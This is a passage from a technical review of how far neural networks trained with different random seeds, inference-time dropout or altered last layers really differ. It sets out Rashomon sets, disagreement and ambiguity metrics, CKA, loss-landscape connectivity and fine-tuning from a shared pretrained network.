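# Random seeds, inference-time dropout and last-layer changes as sources of different neural networks, and what underspecification implies

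## What counts as a different solution?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the function's answers are mostly right. For most tasks, many different settings of the weights reach the same accuracy on the same data, but the resulting networks may give different answers in individual cases, or the same answers based on different evidence. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event.

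To study alternative solutions, researchers can collect several networks in three simple ways. They can change the random seed, use dropout at inference time, or change the last layer. Critics object that the resulting networks are near-copies of one another. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "different" means, because two networks can be far apart by one measure and identical by another.

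### Networks, and why anyone wants several

A network for recognising birds takes in the pixel values of a photograph and passes them through a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as the table of its outputs for a fixed batch of inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The table just before the last layer matters most. The last layer is usually linear, meaning that it scores each label with a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

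Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Each step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The random seed, a number that initializes the computer's random-number generator, determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training with a different seed produces a different network.

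A collection of good networks can help gauge uncertainty. When equally accurate networks give different predictions for a patient, a hospital might send the case to a doctor. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that a lender with several equally accurate models can also pick the one that discriminates least. The lender also owes an explanation to an applicant whom the chosen model rejects but another would have accepted.

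Good models can also help audit a model that only its owner can inspect. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that an offender will reoffend. They computed how much any model in a flexible class could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS score fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. They state that this conclusion assumes at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

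In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for alternative explanations. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "stripes", and then predicts the label from those concepts. One such model may identify a bird species by its wing pattern, and another may do so equally well by the shape of its beak. If an expert has both models and finds that the first depends on a spurious cue, she can switch to the second.

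### The Rashomon set

"Equally good" needs a definition. Fisher and colleagues start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate models, for example all networks of one architecture, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ whose loss $L$ serves as the benchmark. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss exceeds the benchmark by no more than a tolerance ε:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \}$$

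If the loss is the error rate, the reference model errs on 10% of cases and ε is 0.01, then every network in the class with an error rate of at most 11% belongs to the set. The analyst chooses ε, and a generous tolerance lets in models that differ from the reference simply because they are worse. Feng and colleagues set it at 0.03 on the sum of two error rates, one for concepts and one for labels, or about 1.5 percentage points on each. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tried ten values between 0.001 and 0.03 on accuracy alone. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, let the loss grow by a factor instead of a fixed amount. Anyone reusing an ε from another paper therefore has to check whether it applies to a sum of error rates, to accuracy alone or to the factor by which the loss may grow.

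The reference doesn't have to be the best model in the class. Fisher and colleagues would accept a flowchart from an emergency room. Feng and colleagues accept any well-trained neural network, because the true minimum of the loss is hard to find. They also measure the loss on held-out data (examples not used in training), because a large network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones.

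For a neural network, the full Rashomon set is far too large to list. Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, therefore work with an empirical Rashomon set, which consists of $m$ networks that have been produced and checked against the loss tolerance. The variety in this sample is a lower bound on the variety in the full set, so they treat the sample with more disagreement as the better approximation. This rule depends on checking the loss, because bad models also disagree with good ones, and a method that skips the check will look more diverse than it is.

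Apicella and colleagues trained $m = 100$ networks for each condition, after using resampling to test how stably they could estimate the share of trained networks that fall within the tolerance. The estimate had a median standard deviation of about 0.10 with 10 networks and about 0.03 with 100. They also note that an empirical set contains only networks that the chosen training procedures can reach. Training more networks with the same procedures does not fix this. A thousand networks from one method may all lie in one small region of the Rashomon set, which cannot be detected from their number alone.

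### Different weights

The crudest sense of "different" is a difference in weights, and on its own it tells very little. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, that is, units between input and output:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 0.5$ the hidden units give 1 and 0.5, so the output is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. Now let the two units trade places, each taking its own weights along:

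$$g(x) = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

A computer stores the incoming weights as (2, −1) for the first network and (−1, 2) for the second, and the outgoing weights as (3, 5) and (5, 3). Compared position by position, every weight has changed. The output is still 5.5, and the two networks agree for every other $x$ as well, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general identity for a hidden layer of $N$ units and any reordering π:

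$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top} x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top} x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, $a_j$ its outgoing weights and σ the nonlinear function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. ReLU units also allow a continuous family of copies. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

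In practice, according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks that start from different random weights end up far apart in weight space but express similar functions, and recent work suggests that they may lie close together once reordered units are taken into account. Feng and colleagues make the same point when they call many near-optimal networks "numerically distinct but semantically redundant".

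### Different outputs

Labels have a fixed meaning, so reordering cannot hide a difference between two networks' labels. Suppose networks A, B, C and D each sort the same ten photographs into two species with 90% accuracy. A mislabels only photograph 1, B only photograph 2, C only photograph 3 and D only photograph 4.

Predictive disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models give different labels. A and B differ on photographs 1 and 2, so their disagreement is 0.2. Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, write it as

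$$\mathrm{Dis}(f, g) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne g(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two models in a set give different labels. In the example, the models disagree on photographs 1 to 4 out of ten, so ambiguity is 0.4. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if one other model in the set replaced the reference model. With A as the reference, each of the other three models would change two of the ten labels, so discrepancy is 0.2. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels et al., 2022) defines both quantities for risk scores and gives ambiguity a practical interpretation, as how often a user would abstain if she refused to decide whenever a competing good model gave a conflicting prediction.

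Ambiguity never falls as networks are added to the set. Without D, it would be 0.3. A figure from 10 networks therefore can't be compared with a figure from 100, whereas average pairwise disagreement doesn't systematically rise with the number of networks. Accuracy also limits disagreement. Two networks can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so two that are each 98% accurate differ on at most 4% of inputs. Disagreement on an easy benchmark therefore has to be low, even if the networks work very differently inside.

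Comparing probabilities can reveal differences that comparing labels misses. If one network gives the two species probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, both predict the same label, but the total variation distance between their outputs (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.3. Eerlings and colleagues use this distance as a soft counterpart to label disagreement.

### Different representations

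Units have no fixed order or meaning, which makes representations harder to compare than labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got round this by comparing how each network arranges the inputs. If both networks place photographs 1 and 2 close together and photograph 3 far away, they agree, whichever units do the work. Their score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' tables for the same inputs, after subtracting from each column its mean. The linear version is then

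$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores rotations of the representation, reorderings of the units and any change of scale that applies to all units equally.

Suppose the first network has two units before its last layer. On four photographs, one unit has the values (2, 2, 0, 0) and the other has (2, 0, 2, 0). Centring each unit's values by subtracting their mean gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1).

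| The second network's two units | CKA with the first network |
|---|---|
| The same units in swapped order | 1 |
| Unit 1 the same, unit 2 now (2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.5 |
| Unit 1 three times as large, unit 2 the same | 0.78 |

In the last row, the next layer can undo the tripling by dividing one weight by three, so the two networks can be the same function from photograph to label and still score 0.78. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this deliberately, because a measure that ignored every invertible linear change would rate any two full-rank representations as identical if both had at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison. They also argue that the size of a pattern carries information, because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large patterns.

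However, small patterns barely affect CKA. Suppose unit 1 is ten times as large in both networks and unit 2 is again unrelated between them. CKA is then 0.9999, even though the last layer could base every label on unit 2. A CKA near 1 is therefore good evidence that two networks share their dominant features, but weaker evidence that they share the features that decide the label.

Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the last layer. But networks with similar outputs may still have quite dissimilar representations.

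### Different reasons for the same output

Imagine a dataset in which every bird of one species has striped wings and a hooked beak, and every bird of the other has plain wings and a straight beak. A network that uses only the wings and a network that uses only the beak will give the same label to every test photograph. Predictive disagreement, ambiguity and discrepancy are all zero. A striped bird with a straight beak would separate the two networks, but the test set contains none. (The data leave open which feature to use, which is a simple case of what the literature calls underspecification.)

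Black and colleagues use the term procedural multiplicity for equally accurate models that differ in how they reach their predictions. They note that any two models with different decision surfaces must give different predictions for some possible input, but nobody will observe this if the data contains no such input. In an example they take from Anders and colleagues, two credit-scoring models make identical predictions on every data point, but the explanation for one is based on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments.

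Seeing such a difference requires a measure of what a model relies on. Fisher and colleagues scramble one feature across the inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the answer, and divide the loss after scrambling by the loss before. A ratio of 2 means the loss doubled, and a ratio of 1 means the model did not rely on the feature. Dong and Rudin collect these values for all features into one vector per model. Feng and colleagues build their vectors with SHAP, a method that scores each concept by its contribution to the prediction.

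Cosine similarity compares two such vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The wings-only and beak-only networks, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0. Two networks that use both features in opposite proportions, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), score 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47.

Coarser measures count features. Apicella and colleagues take the *k* most important features for each of two models and report the share that appears in both lists. If one network relies mainly on wings and beak and another on beak and tail, they overlap by 0.5. Feng and colleagues report concept coverage, the number of distinct concepts in the combined top-ten lists of all models. For ten models, it ranges from 10 (identical lists) to 100 (no shared concepts), if the dataset has that many concepts. All these scores depend on the explanation method as well as the network, and Apicella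 and colleagues caution that low agreement is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

### The three cheap methods and the claim against them

Retraining means training the same architecture again on the same data with another random seed. Inference-time dropout starts from one trained network and randomly switches off or rescales units while the network is in use, so each random mask gives a slightly different model. Hsu and colleagues report that this method is 20 to 5,000 times faster than baselines such as retraining. A third approach keeps the representation fixed and varies only the last layer, to find other final weights that do nearly as well. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly et al., 2025) does this for networks that classify an image by its likeness to learned prototypes. It describes the good last layers as an ellipsoid in weight space. A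 user can draw new models from this ellipsoid or select those that give an unwanted prototype no weight.

Feng and colleagues hold that such methods usually produce "diversity concentrated in the output layer or local variation rather than genuine functional divergence". They say that networks from injected randomness often rely on similar representations and that changing the linear layer explores only a small part of the model space, so these methods give limited insight into other lines of reasoning that the data support. By "functional" they evidently mean more than labels, since their own measures compare concept predictions and SHAP vectors. Their introduction, where they make these claims, cites sources for the methods but none for these conclusions, so the support has to come from their experiments and other people's measurements.

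For last-layer changes, the claim is partly true by construction, because the representation stays the same and CKA just before the last layer is exactly 1. How much can be achieved by reweighting these fixed features remains an open question. Dropout does change the representation, but every mask acts on the same trained weights. Its starting point can fairly be called local, but how far it moves from there has to be tested empirically.

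Retraining is the hard case. Two runs may share only the architecture, the data and the training recipe, and nothing in the procedure confines the second network to the neighbourhood of the first. Eerlings and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as global exploration of the Rashomon set, but object that it takes a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee that the new networks will perform equally well. Their description of retraining as global is close to the opposite of what Feng and colleagues say about random seeds, and only measurements on retrained networks can settle the disagreement.

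## How different are networks trained from different random seeds?

A new random seed can change more than the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the recipe uses dropout during training, which switches off random units at every step, the seed also determines which units those are. The networks discussed here all train from scratch. (In fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed has less left to change.)

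### Starting weights, data order and dropout masks

Apicella and colleagues measured these sources of randomness separately. For each of five datasets, they trained four pools of 100 networks. They varied only the starting weights in the first pool, only the data order in the second, only the dropout masks in the third, and all three in the fourth, as ordinary retraining does. They repeated this for four batch sizes (the number of examples used in each training step), for a total of 8,000 networks.

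Three of the datasets are tables of numbers describing spoken letters (ISOLET), handwritten digits and synthetic waveforms. The experiments on these used a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The other two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles), contain small images, and the experiments on them used ResNet-20, a convolutional network. All runs used a dropout rate of 0.5, but only during training, so each run still yields one fixed network, unlike with inference-time dropout.

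For each pool, they recorded the size of the empirical Rashomon set, its ambiguity and the agreement between attribution maps. An attribution map scores each input feature, such as a pixel, by its contribution to a prediction. They compared maps only where two networks gave an input the same label, so low overlap suggests that the networks used different evidence for the same answer.

On the tabular datasets, the starting weights mattered most. This table gives accuracies and standard deviations for ISOLET at a batch size of 32. The other columns show the usual pattern on tabular data.

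| What varies | Accuracy | Rashomon set | Ambiguity | Attribution overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2 ± 1.6% | smallest | highest | lower |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2% | mostly largest | lower | higher |
| Dropout masks | 86.3 ± 0.9% | mostly second | lower | higher |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5% | near starting weights | near starting weights | lower |

The size of each set depends on how widely accuracy varies, because Apicella and colleagues compare each network with the best one in its pool. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the ISOLET figures and a tolerance of three percentage points, about 26 of the 100 networks with different starting weights would then qualify, against about 80 of those with different dropout masks. The smaller set therefore means that more networks fell short of the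 pool's best, not that fewer solutions exist. Ambiguity is more informative, because adding networks to a set cannot lower it, yet the smaller sets here had more.

On the image datasets, the sources of randomness were much harder to tell apart. Ambiguity typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST but reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where every pool averaged around 86% accuracy. Attribution overlap also depended less on the source. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features in every run, so that randomness mainly affects the final classifier. Feng and colleagues make a similar claim about random seeds, but Apicella and colleagues offer theirs only as a hypothesis. They never trained both architectures on the same dataset, so they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the data.

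Earlier studies disagree about whether starting weights or data order matters more. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that starting weights had a larger effect, though the effect of data order grew with the learning rate (the size of training steps). Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, lists studies on both sides. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the data order made no difference, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more than starting weights.

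Perhaps the source of a difference matters little because training amplifies any difference, however small. According to Jordan, Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in the starting weights and got as much disagreement as between separate runs (*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, 2021). Jordan reproduced the effect but found that it depended on the length of training. Fort and colleagues found that on graphics processors, two runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions, while on Google's TPU chips such runs matched exactly. The ranking that Apicella and colleagues found may therefore be specific to small networks on tabular data.

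### How often two runs disagree

Two networks with the same error rate $e$ can disagree on any share of inputs from zero to $2e$. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the actual share is close to $e$. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Some pairs differed in starting weights, some in data order, and some were trained on separate halves of the data.

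Two networks trained on the same examples disagreed only slightly less than two trained on different examples, although one would expect them to disagree much less. For pairs trained on the same data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so networks with 10% error disagreed on roughly 8% to 10% of inputs.

When there are only two possible labels, the error rates of two networks and how often they disagree determine how many mistakes they share, because each disagreement means exactly one network is wrong. Suppose each network errs on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 10%. Their error rates add up to 20%, which counts each shared error twice. Subtracting the 10% where only one network errs leaves 10%, so both are wrong on 5% of inputs, or half of each network's mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%.

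Fort and colleagues derived a similar benchmark for more than two labels. If two networks with accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ make unrelated errors on a task with $C$ classes, they disagree on a share

$$d = (1-a^*)\,a + (1-a)\,a^* + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the inputs. The first two terms cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the third covers inputs on which both are wrong in different ways. For two networks with 90% accuracy and ten classes, $d$ is 18.9%, about twice what Jiang and colleagues would lead one to expect. The retrained networks of Fort and colleagues also fell short of this limit. Retraining clearly produces different predictions, but the runs have far more mistakes in common than chance would give them.

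Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why disagreement nearly equals error. If a share $q$ of many runs labels a photograph "species A" and the rest label it "species B", two runs picked at random disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. The group of runs is calibrated if a share $q$ of all photographs with this split really shows species A. A run picked at random then mistakes B for A with probability $q(1-q)$ and A for B with probability $(1-q)q$, so its probability of error is also $2q(1-q)$. Averaged over all photographs, disagreement therefore equals error.

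Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of the result for any random training procedure, but they don't explain why calibration holds in practice. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. They add that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

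### Lucky seeds and independent errors

Although runs differ in their predictions, training many networks and keeping the best one gains almost nothing in the setting Jordan tested. Jordan trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. But when Jordan split the test set into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02%. Correcting for the limited size of the test set made the estimated variance in accuracy about 20 times smaller.

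Jordan also found that, across runs, errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Only five pairs of images in the whole test set departed from independence by more than 2%. Networks can still share mistakes, as described above, because a hard image is hard for most runs.

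The near-independence of errors on different images is evidence about whether different seeds lead to different lines of reasoning. Suppose half the seeds gave networks that look at a bird's wings and the other half gave networks that look at its beak. The beak networks would tend to misclassify photographs with a hidden beak, so errors on those photographs would be correlated across runs. Jordan's data make large blocks of such photographs unlikely on CIFAR-10. The data don't rule out different strategies that succeed and fail on the same test images, as when every striped bird also has a hooked beak. Jordan names two exceptions to the general finding. Runs differ substantially in true accuracy when training is unstable and when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

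Independent errors also make sense of the small, quarrelsome Rashomon sets that Apicella and colleagues found. Let $e_i$ be the share of runs that get test input $i$ wrong, and $n$ the number of test inputs. If errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i (1 - e_i)$$

and with two labels the average pairwise disagreement is $\frac{2}{n} \sum_i e_i (1 - e_i)$. Both contain the same sum. A source of randomness that makes runs disagree more will also spread their accuracies, so fewer of them come close to the best. On ISOLET, though, the networks with different starting weights vary more than this can explain. With about 1,560 test recordings, independent errors allow a standard deviation of at most 0.9 percentage points, and it was 1.6. Some starting weights apparently do give better networks there.

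*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives more recent measurements from a less standard setting. The networks in each pair have different training histories, so the seed is not the only source of difference. After 10,000 more training steps under the same conditions, the two groups of networks averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, and the pairs disagreed on 2.74% of inputs. Networks this accurate can disagree on at most about 2.9%. If both figures come from the same test inputs, the paired networks shared almost no mistakes, and they disagreed almost twice as often as the rule of Jiang and colleagues predicts. If so, what a network learns first may make predictions differ more than the seed does.

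### Distance and connection between solutions

Fort and colleagues also compared the weights of retrained networks. They trained three convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 64% to 90%, the most accurate of these designs on CIFAR-100, and a larger network on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. The weight vectors of two runs were almost perpendicular, but this alone is weak evidence that the networks differ, because reordering the units can have the same effect. Reordering probably doesn't explain all of the difference, however. *FlowGenesis* (2026), a study of networks that adjust their own size during training, matched up the units of different runs before comparing weights and still found a similarity of only 0.41 to 0.45. Those runs gave the same prediction for 90.3% to 91.5% of inputs.

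Fort and colleagues' better evidence comes from comparing predictions. Snapshots from a single run gave similar predictions, while the end points of separate runs differed much more. On a two-dimensional map of predictions, each run formed its own cluster. The gap between separate runs and snapshots of one run was larger on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified images of house numbers, the average divergence between their output probabilities was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 within one run. Fort and colleagues conclude that different starting weights lead to different "modes", meaning different functions, regardless of how the weights compare.

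The strongest geometrical argument that networks trained from different seeds are alike is that low-loss paths connect them. Averaging the weights of two such networks position by position usually gives a high loss, but Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues built a similar path by taking points on the straight line between two networks and adjusting the weights at each point until the training loss was low again. Accuracy stayed almost constant along the path, but the predictions changed considerably. A low-loss path therefore shows that good solutions lie in one connected region, but that region may contain quite different functions.

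A straight path is a stricter test. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes retrained networks as reliably ending up in different basins, with regions of high loss on the straight line between them. It also cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues, who let several runs share the early part of training and then gave each its own data order. If the split came late enough, the runs ended in the same basin, and averaging their weights did little harm. The basin thus seems to depend on the starting weights and the early part of training. This fits the strong effect of starting weights in the experiments of Apicella and colleagues, although their runs with different data orders split at the first step.

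### Shared and private features

Comparing two networks' predictions or weights doesn't show whether they rely on the same features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most closely over the validation images. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 for the worst pairs to nearly 1 for the best. Some features appeared in every network, while others had no close counterpart. Matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

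Matching units one to one can overstate how much two networks differ. In an example from Li and colleagues, one network might represent faces with six units and another network with five. The five could cover the same range of faces, but one-to-one matching would leave one of the six unmatched. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks span common subspaces even where the individual units differ.

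CKA avoids this problem because it compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and tested how often each similarity measure could match a layer to the corresponding layer in another network. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the older methods based on canonical correlation. *Visual perception of liquids* compared 100 networks that differed in starting weights and data order, and reported that CKA in the first layer was only marginally below 1.

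The 99.3% figure shows that the fifth layer of one network, for example, resembles the fifth layer of another more than it resembles the fourth or sixth. This could be true even if the resemblance were modest, so the figure doesn't measure how similar the layers are. Kornblith and colleagues also found that in the 64-unit layer just before the output, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, as many as CIFAR-10 has classes.

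In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. All were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. At each layer, they measured the distance between a network's responses to every pair of 1,000 test images, then computed how much of the variance in these distances two networks shared. The shared variance fell steadily with depth, to 44% in the last convolutional layer. When they replaced the images of each class by their average, the shared variance in that layer was 88%.

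Two runs therefore closely match in how they arrange the classes relative to each other, but much less in how they arrange individual photographs within a class. Training for classification rewards a network for separating the classes but puts little constraint on how it arranges the photographs within each one. The networks were most alike after the first pass through the data and grew more different as training continued.

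The apparent size of the differences depends on the measure and the network. The 44% comes from distances based on correlation, while Euclidean distance gave 74% for the same layer. The lowest figure was 71% for a second architecture and 62% for AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Mehrer and colleagues also found that networks that differed only in starting weights were about as dissimilar as networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same classes. This is evidence against the view that retraining yields near-copies. But the last layers may ignore much of the variation within a class, in which case that variation would not affect the labels.

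Model stitching, the subject of *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), addresses this question more directly. The experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, then checks whether the hybrid still classifies well. If it does, the first network's features contain the information the second network's later layers need, in a form that a simple conversion can recover. But the connecting layer can select the useful part of a representation and discard the rest, so the hybrid can classify well even if each network has features that the other lacks.

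The ReSi benchmark, as *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes it, tests whether similarity scores reflect behaviour. It takes networks that differ only in their seed and correlates the similarity of their representations with the differences in their outputs. One test uses differences in accuracy. By Jordan's account, these are mostly noise once training has converged, so even a perfect measure of similarity might do badly on this test. Another test compares predictions input by input, which seems fairer.

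### The effect of width

Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks (those with more units per layer) learned more similar representations. As width increased, CKA between runs approached 1, first in the early layers and later in the deep ones. This suggests that retraining large networks yields less variety, at least in their dominant features.

Recent work on sparse autoencoders found the opposite trend for individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained such autoencoders with different seeds and counted how many features had a match in the other run:

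| Features in the dictionary | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

The largest dictionary could also use twice as many features per input, so it differed in more than width. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found an average match of 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features and cites about 30% for large ones.

These autoencoders describe another network's activity rather than classify inputs, so we can't assume their numbers apply to classifiers. The two trends are still compatible, because CKA mainly reflects the largest patterns, which wide networks may learn reliably, whereas a feature count gives rare and common features equal weight. Li and colleagues had already inferred from their unmatched units that networks do not always learn the rarer features. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four language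 models with different seeds also had very similar large-scale structure, with finer differences that the study did not explain. Wide classifiers trained from different seeds could therefore have a CKA near 1 and still differ in their rare features.

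## What changes when every run starts from the same pretrained network?

To build a network for a specific task, developers now usually take one already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on a smaller dataset for the task (fine-tuning). For classification, they usually replace the last layer with a new one that has random weights. A new seed then changes only the starting weights of this layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples. In the smaller version of BERT, a language network from 2018, the new layer for a task with three labels has about 2,300 weights, while roughly 110 million pretrained weights are the same at the start of every run. Feng and colleagues also start from a pretrained network, which may partly explain their complaint about random seeds.

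### One region of the loss landscape

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested how much starting from the same pretrained network matters for images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, on chest X-rays and on three sets of pictures (photographs, clip art and quick drawings). They also trained the same architecture on the same data from random weights. For each pair of networks, they measured accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

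Accuracy never dropped noticeably along the line between two fine-tuned copies, and some networks on that line did slightly better than both copies. It dropped clearly between two networks trained from scratch, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies also ended up much closer together. On clip art, their weights were 178 apart, compared with 822 for networks trained from scratch. Even copies fine-tuned on different sets of pictures seemed to share one basin.

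Fine-tuned copies also had more similar features than networks trained from scratch. On the X-rays, CKA between two fine-tuned copies ranged from 0.16 to 0.82 depending on the layer, while between networks trained from scratch it never exceeded 0.05. Such low values are hard to reconcile with the studies of networks trained from scratch described earlier, one of which found a first-layer CKA of nearly 1, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

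Neyshabur and colleagues add that fine-tuned copies make similar mistakes, but the effect in their counts is modest. On the X-ray task, which consists of five yes-or-no diagnoses, fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch were about equally accurate. Two fine-tuned copies disagreed on 16% to 32% fewer images than two networks trained from scratch, depending on the disease. On clip art, there were 1,203 images that exactly one of two fine-tuned copies got right, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the networks trained from scratch were far less accurate (58% against 74%), so they had more mistakes to differ in. When one fine-tuned copy was wrong, the other was right about 16% of the time, compared with about 13% for networks trained from scratch. Two copies in one basin can evidently differ in their errors about as much as networks from separate basins.

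In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its members all start from the same pretrained network. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and it gains accuracy only where they differ. They compared five ResNet-50s fine-tuned from one pretrained network with five fine-tuned from separately pretrained networks. The separately pretrained ensemble was more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.42 on SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs.

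They also tried to get more variety from a single pretrained network by raising the learning rate again after fine-tuning, so that the weights moved further. Moderate settings helped, but stronger ones pushed the networks out of the basin and made both the individual networks and the ensemble worse. The best variant started each additional network from the first fine-tuned one. On SUN-397, it raised the ensemble's accuracy from 62.23% to 64.20%, close to the 64.65% for separate pretraining. On CIFAR-10, it sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. So on at least some tasks, the basin contains more useful variety than changing the seed produces.

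### One hundred copies of BERT

Fine-tuned copies can differ much more on language tasks than these results suggest. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network labels the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

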